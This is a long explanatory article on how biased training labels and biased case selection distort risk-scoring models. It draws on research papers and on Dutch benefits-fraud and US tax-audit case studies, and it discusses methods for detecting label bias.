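Developers often give a model every input they have, on the assumption that it will ignore anything useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that with biased labels this can make predictions of the truth less accurate. They compared the best possible predictions of the label L from some inputs X with the best possible predictions from X and an extra input Z. The change in average squared error against the truth, Y, is:

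error with Z − error without Z = E[Var(L | X)] − E[Var(L | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(prediction with Z, Y | X)]

The first two terms together measure how much Z improves the fit to the labels, which is never negative. The last term measures whether the predictions made with Z rise and fall with the truth among cases with the same X. If they do not, or if they move in the opposite direction, fitting the labels better makes the model worse at predicting the truth.

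In the running example, the last term is zero because the department is unrelated to the truth among alerts with the same behaviour. Clear alerts contribute no error, and ambiguous ones make up a fifth of all alerts. Adding the department lowers the average squared error against the labels from 0.048 to 0.040 and raises it against the truth from 0.040 to 0.048. This result does not depend on the 50% cutoff.

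Adding the department could improve the estimates if A really were riskier than B. With two departments of equal size, the formula implies that it helps only if the real gap between them is more than half the gap in the labels. Analysts label 40 percentage points more of A's ambiguous alerts as breaches, so A's true rate would have to be more than 20 points higher than B's.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also give a simpler condition for a single extra input that adds a fixed amount per unit to the prediction. It is better to leave the input out if, among cases with the same X, it is uncorrelated with the truth or its correlations with the truth and the label have opposite signs. When the labels contain only independent random errors, the usual advice to add inputs generally holds.

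Their main example compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on crime but police there catch more offenders, the person living there has probably committed fewer offences than the other. They are therefore less likely to commit another crime, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise their risk score when it should lower it.

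An earlier version, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), sets out equations in which arrests depend on policing, behaviour and chance, and people who offended before are more likely to offend again. With the effect strengths used in the paper's simulation and no link between neighbourhood and crime, the best linear prediction of future arrests gives policing a weight of +0.37, whereas the best prediction of future crime would give it −0.08.

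The same could happen in the company. If two employees have each had three alerts escalated, and one works in the distrusted department, that employee has probably done less to warrant them. A model trained on dispositions would still learn that working in that department makes the next escalation more likely.

It can be hard to establish whether the condition holds in practice. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested it on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, but they had no record of actual crime, so they simulated it. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if they assumed that, among people of the same age with the same arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend. It did harm if they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data could not show which assumption was right.

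A health example had a better measure of the truth. Hospitals use predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although they want to find those with the greatest need. Two models were trained to predict future costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with the 128 that remained after past costs and demographic details were removed. Regardless of how many places were available, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients, who tend to incur lower costs than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. The released data were a synthetic copy of real records, made to protect patients' privacy.

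### Does bias in always mean bias out?

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed that biased training data can produce a model with the opposite bias when the original bias affects whom people examine rather than what they conclude.

In the earlier example, two departments each had 100 alerts and ten thefts. Analysts escalated an alert from the distrusted department if it had one suspicious detail, but required two from the trusted department. As a result, they escalated 36 alerts from the distrusted department, nine of them thefts, and 15 from the trusted one, six of them thefts. Suppose investigators now examine every escalated alert and always find the truth, but the data do not record the suspicious details. What a model learns then depends on which alerts and labels the company gives it.

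| What the model learns to predict | Alerts used in training | Distrusted department | Trusted department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the investigation found a theft | Investigated alerts only | 25% | 40% |
| Whether an analyst escalated the alert | All | 36% | 15% |
| Whether anyone found a theft, with uninvestigated alerts counted as harmless | All | 9% | 6% |

The true rate is 10% in both departments, but a model trained only on the results of investigations would rate the trusted department as riskier. That department's alerts had to look worse before anyone investigated them, so a larger share of its investigations found something. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that the more biased the investigators are against a group, the lower the risk such a model predicts for that group. With either of the other two kinds of label, more bias raises the predicted risk.

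Reversal requires four things. First, outcomes must exist only for the cases that people chose to examine, and the model must learn from those cases alone. Second, the bias must be a lower bar for examining one group. Third, the people who chose the cases must have used information missing from the data. If the company recorded the number of suspicious details, for example, the model could learn that 40% of alerts with at least two are thefts in both departments. Fourth, the examination itself must be unbiased. Investigators would break this condition by planting evidence, ignoring it, or reading ambiguous evidence as guilt.

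Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013, including more than 350,000 searches. They deleted some searches to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans, and hid the officers' stated reasons from the models. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict whether officers would search someone placed more.

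The reversal is not fair either, because 25% and 40% in the table are both far too high, and the trusted department now looks worse than it is. The reversal also complicates the case for deleting the department column, because a model that cannot identify the distrusted department cannot correct for the weaker evidence against it. But in the running example, the labels are verdicts on every alert, as in the second row of the table, so a model trained on them inherits the bias.

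#### Learning from inconsistent decisions

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes another way a model can be less biased than the people it learned from. If biased people are also inconsistent, they sometimes choose someone they would normally reject, and the model can learn from the outcome what their bias made them miss.

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview, one from a famous college and one from an obscure college. The famous-college candidates would pass the interview 30% of the time and the obscure-college candidates 60%, but the recruiter prefers famous colleges. The company labels candidates who are interviewed and pass "success" and everyone else "failure".

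If the recruiter picks the obscure college 40% of the time, on a whim, then 24% of its candidates are picked and succeed (40% × 60%), compared with 18% of the others (60% × 30%). A model trained on these labels will always pick the obscure college, which is the better choice. If the recruiter picks it only 20% of the time, the figures are 12% and 24%. The model will then always pick the famous college and do worse than the recruiter, who sometimes chose well. In this example, the model learns the better choice only if the recruiter picks the obscure college more than a third of the time.

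Cowgill proved this in general. Without enough inconsistency in the original choices, a model copies the bias or makes its effects worse. Even with enough, it will underestimate the disfavoured group unless those choices were completely random. The inconsistency must also be unrelated to the candidates' quality. A held-out test is again a poor guide, because models fit the data least well in the conditions that let them correct the most bias.

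In a field experiment, Cowgill tested a model trained on one company's past hiring of software engineers. The model scored about 40,000 applications and rated roughly 800 highly enough to enter the experiment. Half of these candidates, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the interviewers did not know which ones. Candidates whom only the model would have chosen were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than those whom recruiters also favoured. More of them came from non-elite colleges or lacked a referral. The largest gains came from the kinds of candidates that recruiters had judged inconsistently.

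Inconsistency in choosing candidates can't correct the model if the outcomes are also too biased. Suppose interviewers unfairly fail more than half of the obscure-college candidates who deserve to pass. That group's recorded pass rate then drops below the famous colleges' 30%, so the model won't learn to prefer it, even though it is the better group.

The analysts in the running example are also inconsistent, since they mark some of A's ambiguous alerts as breaches and not others. No independent outcome later shows which labels were right, so this inconsistency cannot reveal that the analysts were wrong about A. Training can only average it out, and whether that helps depends on the model. If the analysts' decisions on ambiguous alerts were unrelated to the truth, their labels are right for about 91% of all alerts. The behaviour-only model does better, at 96%, much as Epping and colleagues'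 networks missed fewer blasts than some of the labels they learned from. The model given the department does slightly worse than the analysts, at 90%. The analysts wrongly accused 960 of the 1,600 innocent employees behind A's ambiguous alerts, and this model wrongly flags all 1,600.

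## What has been found in systems trained on investigators' and moderators' decisions?

Real systems seldom come with a record of which decisions were correct. If a model flags one group more often than another, its labels may be biased, investigators may have chosen that group's cases differently, the designers may have given the model group membership as a risk factor, or people in the group may actually break the rules more often.

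Outsiders rarely have enough information to tell these explanations apart. The Netherlands is a partial exception, because a series of scandals over benefit fraud led regulators and journalists to scrutinise several models trained on officials' decisions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch government covers part of parents' childcare costs. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so an error in an application can leave a family with a large debt. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. Toeslagen shut the model down for good in July 2020.

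The model is notorious for its part in a national scandal. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. But in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International also blames rigid laws, ruthless debt recovery and officials who refused to explain their decisions. A family could lose all its childcare benefit over a missing signature on a childcare contract. We therefore can't infer how often the model was wrong from the number of victims.

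#### What the labels recorded

The fullest description of the labels is in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister. Staff trained the model on thousands of applications that colleagues had checked by hand and found to be correct or incorrect. The "incorrect" label therefore covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate deception by parents. At first the examples came mostly from earlier manual checks. Later, staff added applications that the model had selected and some chosen at random.

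Each month the model gave every pending application a score between 0 and 1, based on several dozen indicators such as income and the distance between home and nursery. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then checked the applications with the highest scores. During these checks, new applicants waited for their money, sometimes for months, and existing claimants waited for any increase they had asked for.

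The staff who checked an application did not know its score or why the model had selected it. This should have prevented the kind of anchoring that Eickhoff found among crowd workers, although staff may have guessed that most of the applications they received looked risky.

The labels had other weaknesses. If a parent did not send in documents, or if Toeslagen failed to record them properly, staff could wrongly reduce the benefit. The application would then presumably have entered the training data as "incorrect" even if every figure in it was right. Amnesty International also describes how the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a financial incentive to find fault. That incentive could have increased the number of "incorrect" labels, but it does not by itself explain why the model would treat foreigners differently from Dutch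 citizens.

#### Why nationality was in the model

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, alone or alongside another. Not having it raised the applicant's risk score.

The ministry gives two reasons for including it. While staff were developing the model, the country was preoccupied with the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff also had the impression that foreign applicants found the forms difficult and made more mistakes. The first reason looks like availability bias, since one memorable case made a whole category of people seem risky. The second could have been a fair observation, organisational bias or both.

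Toeslagen tested whether each indicator predicted the labels before using it, and nationality did. That could mean foreign applicants made more mistakes, that staff judged them more strictly, or that the early examples included an unusual selection of foreign applicants. The ministry's description is not detailed enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The nationality indicator then counted for less each year, as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. The ministry suggests that clearer guidance, some of it in other languages, may have helped foreign applicants avoid mistakes. The first examples may also have exaggerated the difference between Dutch and foreign applicants, and later ones may have corrected it. Either way,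 the staff's verdicts did not keep confirming the original suspicion, which they would have done if a biased model and biased checkers had been reinforcing each other. Hiding the scores from staff may have helped prevent this.

Other indicators could still mark vulnerable families as risky. One of the most predictive was the share of childcare costs that parents paid themselves, because staff found more errors among those who paid little. The state refunded up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and a third for high-income ones, so this indicator was also a proxy for income. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families earning under €20,000 were over-represented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. The ministry attributes this partly to the size of the benefits poorer families receive, but accepts that bias may have contributed.

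#### What the regulator and Amnesty established

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020) presents the Dutch data protection authority's investigation into the tax authority's use of nationality. In 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks, but the director of Toeslagen, its benefits department, corrected this in 2019. The regulator found documents showing that nationality was used as an indicator from March 2016 to October 2018. Earlier training records did not exist, although the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013.

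The regulator concluded that this use was unlawful, because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory, because nothing justified the difference in treatment. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the model had no indicator of lawful residence, only the much cruder one of whether the applicant was Dutch.

Officials also showed suspicion of foreigners in work that didn't involve the model. In July 2013, for example, an official ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality to look for signs of organised fraud. The regulator found this kind of search discriminatory as well. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the tax authority's handling of nationality data, according to Computable, a Dutch technology news site.

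Amnesty International called the model racial profiling, arguing that its use of nationality as a risk factor revealed an assumption that people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. This criticism, like the regulator's, concerns the model's inputs and would apply even if every label had been correct.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, of people it suspected of fraud. The ministry's letter does not describe this list as a source of the model's labels, so the list's existence is not evidence that the model learned from those suspicions. The best-supported explanation for the model's use of nationality is that a designer chose to include it. Label bias may have made that choice look justified, but nobody has shown that it did.

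When Toeslagen began designing a replacement in 2020, it decided not to reuse the old examples. The new system selected applications with specific oddities, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, and caseworkers knew the reason for each selection. In 2021, Toeslagen tried it on 500 rent benefit applications.

### Rotterdam's ranking of welfare recipients

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021, it used a model to rank them by their supposed risk of fraud, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model and its code through public records requests. The city also disclosed part of the training data by accident.

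The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article from the same investigation, the city had found that half of them had broken the rules. The rule-breakers were labelled "yes fraud", whether they had made honest mistakes or cheated deliberately. Rotterdam said that many violations arose because recipients must immediately report small changes in income or living arrangements, through a process that many of them do not understand.

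Calling every violation fraud makes the label misleading, even if investigators applied it consistently. Someone who reads Dutch poorly is probably more likely to miss a reporting deadline, so a model could correctly learn that poor Dutch predicts a violation. Officials could then wrongly treat poor Dutch as a sign of dishonesty.

#### What the model knew about people

The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender and about 20 that concerned language. Ethnicity and place of birth were not included, but language can be a proxy for ethnicity, and the Rotterdam Court of Audit warned that using fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination.

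Another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as a note that someone's clothes or make-up were unsuitable for a job application. The software converted each written comment to 1 and each empty field to 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would affect fraud scores.

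Even a blank field could reveal something about a person's identity. Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers were less likely to comment on matters such as attitude when a person had poor language skills. Leaving those fields blank slightly raised the score of a fictional migrant worker.

#### What the tests found

Lighthouse Reports ran two kinds of test. In the first, it compared the scores of real people in the training data. In the second, it copied everyone's records, changed one characteristic or a few related ones, and scored the copies. In both, it counted a person as flagged if their score was high enough to be in the top 10% of scores in the original data.

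| Who was likelier to be flagged | Real records | Records with only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| People with poor Dutch, compared with fluent speakers | – | 2.2 times |
| People who had not passed the language requirement, compared with those who had | Almost 2 times | More than 1.5 times |
| Women, compared with men | – | 1.25 times |
| People struggling financially, compared with others | More than 2 times | – |

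Combined characteristics had larger effects. When the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than 26% of them, over five times as many as when everyone had the profile of a single Dutch man.

Caseworkers' opinions also affected the ranking. The journalists took a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam and changed his record step by step into that of an Arabic-speaking migrant in shared housing. A caseworker's doubt that he would find a job moved him 3,290 places closer to an investigation. When they turned the same man into a single mother, having two children accounted for 2,134 places. A caseworker's earlier opinion could therefore help trigger a fraud investigation even if all the fraud labels were accurate.

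#### What the tests could not find

The copied records show that the model itself responded to language and gender, but not that it predicted violations badly. The city refused to release the individual labels, so Lighthouse Reports could not, for example, compare how often the model wrongly flagged women and men, or check whether investigators had judged them by the same standard.

The way Rotterdam chose people to investigate probably distorted the training data. The city used random checks, anonymous tips, and themed checks on particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode. About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with about 21% in a random sample.

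The direction of the distortion is harder to work out. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* gives a hypothetical example in which the city chose most men for investigation at random but most women because of tips. Women in the data would then look more dishonest than men, even if they were equally honest overall. But if investigators had needed less evidence to investigate women, the reversal that Rambachan and Roth described would have made women look safer. Rotterdam declined to give details of how it selected the people in the data.

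Age had the strongest influence on the scores, and young people were rated the riskiest. The Pulitzer Center's article dismisses the model's result for young people because the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. That is a good reason to distrust the scores of people under 27, but Lighthouse Reports also found that scores fell with age in ten-year steps, so the records of older people probably contributed to the pattern.

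The model also performed poorly. In the city's own evaluation, it was 50% better than random selection at finding violations. If random checks find violations in 21% of cases, checks on people the model selected would find them in about 32%, and about two out of three investigations would still find nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing". That somewhat understates a 50% improvement, but the gain is small for a system that used such intrusive data.

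Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after a critical external review and its own tests, which found bias that the city could not remove. That year, city councillor Richard Moti had insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city later accepted the journalists' main findings and agreed that language was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it pointed out some people born in the Netherlands also read poorly. It defended the aim of catching changes early, before people ran up large debts.

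The designers' choices explain much of what Lighthouse Reports found. The designers gave the model gender, age, language and caseworkers' opinions as inputs, and they treated mistakes and fraud as the same thing. Biased selection is another plausible cause. Label bias is also possible, but the tests could not detect it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to learn from these scandals. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's decision, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare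 AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check used only 15 inputs, including a person's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect.

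They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The label "investigation-worthy" meant that officials judged an application to have deserved a closer look, for example because it contained a serious error, not that fraud had been proven. The city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that this judgement was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, according to a committee that represented welfare recipients.

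#### The first bias test

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Specialists re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city mainly measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. That share was 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one, and 14% higher for men than for women.

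Lighthouse Reports published a fuller breakdown for the original model. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
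| Labelled "investigation-worthy" | 47% | 60% |

The model was much more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate than a Dutch one. But its flags were also more often right for non-Dutch applicants. Both can be true because the two groups had different rates of "investigation-worthy" labels. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

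All these figures were calculated as if the labels were correct. If officials labelled some harmless non-Dutch applications "investigation-worthy", the real burden on non-Dutch applicants is even greater than the table shows.

#### Caseworkers leaned the other way

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which is unusual. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model was biased in the opposite direction in both cases, so it had not simply copied the caseworkers.

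One explanation is the same reversal that could have affected Rotterdam's data. If caseworkers needed less evidence to refer Dutch applicants and women, a model trained only on investigated cases would have rated those groups as lower risk and flagged more foreigners and men. This fits both the lower share of "investigation-worthy" labels among Dutch applicants and the direction of the model's errors.

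This makes biased selection the most natural explanation for the first model, but it is still a conjecture. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that officials were more likely to wrongly label non-Dutch people as "investigation-worthy", which would be label bias. Non-Dutch applicants may also have made more genuine errors. To tell these explanations apart, the city would have needed to investigate a random sample of applications and have people judge them without knowing the applicants' backgrounds.

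#### The bias reversed again in the pilot

The city reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. In mid-2023, the city therefore began using it on real applications, nearly 1,600 in all.

The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at choosing them. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that reweighting by nationality had widened this gap. The city had not tested for bias against parents.

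Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff for flagging people was too low, because "investigation-worthy" cases were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but the cutoff does not explain why the bias changed direction.

The result could have been partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18% of the women. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 37% of the women, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

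The people who checked the model's flags could also have affected the result. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's official description of Smart Check, an enforcement officer decided whether each flagged application was worth investigating. A flag therefore counted as wrong only if an officer rejected it. Suppose the model flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 in each are blameless. If officers wrongly confirm 5 of the 40 in the first group and 15 in the second, the records will show 35 wrong flags in the first group and 25 in the second. The model would then appear to wrongly flag fewer people in the group the officers distrust. The city had trained its staff not to rely too heavily on the model, but this would not have removed their own opinions about applicants.

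#### Whether to stop

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, could not rule out that the model discriminated, but he and others wanted about another year to improve it. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte.

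In 2022, the committee representing welfare recipients told the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, exposed. He also questioned whether a city should use data about past behaviour to judge what its residents might do next.

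The city justified the model by arguing that caseworkers were biased too, and that a model at least made their bias measurable. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to a process with known biases against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times. Its register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. The entry still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff, though the pilot supported neither claim.

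### What Dutch authorities said in 2026

Dutch public bodies still disagree about whether the government should use such systems. In a letter published in March, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) accepted that the tax authority needs automated risk selection, but insisted that it prevent discrimination when developing, using and updating these tools. The letter also warned that delays in fixing them could lead to tougher enforcement.

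In May, the government-appointed Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme went much further. In *Principes voor profilering* (2026), it called on the government to stop its current use of data-driven profiling. The commission argued that models learn from historical data that already reflect selective checks and discrimination, and that evidence of their benefits is often missing. It said agencies that continue should have to show that their systems do not discriminate. Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026).

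The commission proposes checking either everyone or a random selection of people. Rotterdam's figures allow a rough comparison with checks chosen by the model. If random checks find violations in 21% of cases and the model finds them in about 32%, a city would find around 105 fewer violations per 1,000 checks by choosing at random. But every group would have the same chance of being checked, and the results would not reflect the bias in tips or old risk scores.

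Verdicts can still be unfair when cases are selected at random, though. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis which found that the fraud unit of the UWV, the Dutch employee benefits agency, fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The social affairs minister, Hans Vijlbrief, called for a thorough investigation. The article does not mention a model, and differences in what people had done could partly explain the gap. But if officials punished the same conduct more harshly because of a surname, a model trained on their fines could learn to do so too.

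Systems meant to help people may also expose them to suspicion. Since 2022, Toeslagen has used an algorithm to find parents who may face large childcare debts, so that it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. In 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit worried that what parents told their advisers could end up in fraud investigations, because colleagues who looked for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Toeslagen was still using the algorithm in December 2026 despite its serious flaws, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

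To check for discrimination, an agency may need to know people's ethnicity or other sensitive details so that it can compare how it treats them, but privacy law normally restricts the use of such data. In September 2026, the data protection authority told the finance ministry that the tax authority may use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, as Monterie (2026) reported in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*.

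## How can label bias be detected when nobody knows the right answers?

An auditor who has only the labels cannot tell biased analysts from a department that really breaks the rules more often. In the running example, analysts mark 60% of department A's ambiguous alerts as breaches and 20% of B's. At least three situations would produce those figures.

| What is really happening | Real breaches among A's 2,000 ambiguous alerts | Real breaches among B's 2,000 | Labels of "breach" in A and B |
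|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts are too harsh on A | 400 | 400 | 1,200 and 400 |
| Analysts are right about both | 1,200 | 400 | 1,200 and 400 |
| Analysts are too lenient on B | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 and 400 |

Collecting more labels would not help. Let r be the share of a department's alerts that are real breaches, h the share of those breaches that analysts label correctly, and f the share of harmless alerts that they wrongly label "breach". Then:

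share labelled "breach" = r × h + (1 − r) × f

The company knows only the left-hand side, which is 60% for department A. That fits r = 20%, h = 100% and f = 50% just as well as r = 60%, h = 100% and f = 0%. With a million more alerts, the company could measure the 60% more precisely, but r, h and f would be as uncertain as before.

The auditor therefore needs either information from outside the labels or an assumption. One common assumption is that the groups are equal, so the whole gap in their labels is due to bias. Lenders's thesis on unfairness in automated decisions, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024), objects that real groups often differ in ways that matter to a decision. Outside information is better, but researchers seldom collect it. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observed that papers on algorithmic fairness commonly say that labels might be biased but rarely measure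 the bias.

### The same case under another name

The most direct test is to change only the identity in a case. Some analysts see an alert with A's name on it and others see the same alert with B's. If their labels differ by more than chance would explain, the name must be the reason.

Lenders describes a small experiment of this kind, in which participants predicted students' exam grades from eight short profiles. Some participants saw the profiles with each student's sex swapped. Participants predicted lower grades for some students when the profile was a boy's, but for others the swap made no clear difference. A test that used only one or two profiles could easily have missed the bias.

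A swap shows that the name affects the label, but not which label is right. If analysts mark 60% of alerts as breaches under A's name and 20% under B's, they could be too harsh on A or too lenient on B. A third version with no department, like the anonymous manuscript in Huber and colleagues' peer-review experiment, would show which name changes the verdict. The anonymous verdict can also be wrong, though. And the analysts may have a good reason to consider the department, if A's employees commit more breaches in ways that the alerts do not record.

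The test also covers only the details that the auditor changes, so it would miss an analyst's distrust of people who work late.

### How often suspicions prove right

An easier check is to use the company's existing records to compare each department's success rate, the share of its escalated alerts that turn out to be breaches. A lower rate can be a sign that analysts needed less evidence to escalate. In the earlier example, both departments had ten thefts, but the rate was 25% for the distrusted department and 40% for the trusted one.

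However, success rates can differ even when analysts apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose they escalate every alert with at least a 20% chance of being a breach. In one department, all the escalated alerts have a 25% chance. In the other, half have a 25% chance and half are blatant cases with a 75% chance. The success rates will be 25% and 50%. Blatant cases can also hide an unfairly low threshold for one department by raising its success rate.

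The comparison also relies on the final verdicts, which may be unsound. GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, a 2024 report by the US Congress's watchdog, found this problem at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports workers on low and middle incomes. It judges its choice of cases partly by how often audits change the tax due. But if someone does not answer its letters, the IRS normally rejects the claim and counts the audit as a success.

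Suppose 40% of claims are wrong in each of two groups, but 10% of people audited in the first group and 30% in the second never reply. Counting non-replies as errors, the IRS would record errors in 46% of audits in the first group (10 + 0.4 × 90) and 58% in the second (30 + 0.4 × 70). IRS research found that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. Since planners use past results to decide whom to audit next, GAO warned that they could select people who tend not to reply rather than people who break the rules. The IRS agreed to also calculate the error rate without the non-replies.

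### Investigating cases at random

By investigating a random sample of all its alerts, a company can estimate the real breach rate r, as well as h and f, for each department, and so separate the analysts' skill from their willingness to accuse. *Fairness On The Ground* recommends a method from psychology for this, called signal detection theory. In its usual form, the method converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, written z, and calculates:

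skill = z(h) − z(f)

bar = −½ × [z(h) + z(f)]

In the example with ten thefts in each department, analysts escalated 90% of thefts and 30% of harmless alerts from the distrusted department, compared with 60% and 10% from the trusted one. Their skill at telling thefts from harmless alerts was similar, at 1.8 for the distrusted department and 1.5 for the trusted one. But their bar for escalating was −0.4 for the distrusted department and +0.5 for the trusted one, so they demanded much less evidence before escalating an alert from the distrusted department.

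#### The racial gap in American tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used random audits to find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the results of roughly 780,000 ordinary audits. They also had 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, in which examiners checked returns almost line by line.

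The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. They then calculated the gap in ordinary audits in two ways. Weighting each return by that probability gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. This probably understates the gap, because it counts most people partly in both groups. Fitting a straight line between the probability and the audit rate gave a larger gap, which is probably an overestimate. A comparison with North Carolina voter records, which include race, supported treating the two results as lower and upper limits. These limits imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

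Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. A largely automated system with no information on race chose which of them to audit. Ordinary audits covered only the people this system picked, so they could not show whether Black claimants were audited more because they had underpaid more tax. The researchers therefore took the claimants in the random audits, whose errors they knew, and simulated different ways of choosing the same overall share of them for audit.

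| How the IRS chooses claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had audited the people who underpaid most, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. It audited them more often mainly because it chose to look for wrongly claimed credits instead. Mistakes about which children a person may claim were more common among Black claimants, perhaps partly because the rules are hard on unmarried couples. The claimants with the most hidden business income were disproportionately not Black. The existing approach was also much cheaper per audit, because auditing a return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370,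 compared with $23 for other claimants' returns.

The random audits therefore showed that most of the problem came from the choice of target rather than from auditors' verdicts. They could not rule out biased verdicts altogether, because examiners also decided what counted as an error in the random audits. If examiners had been stricter about Black families' claims, both sets of audits would contain the same bias.

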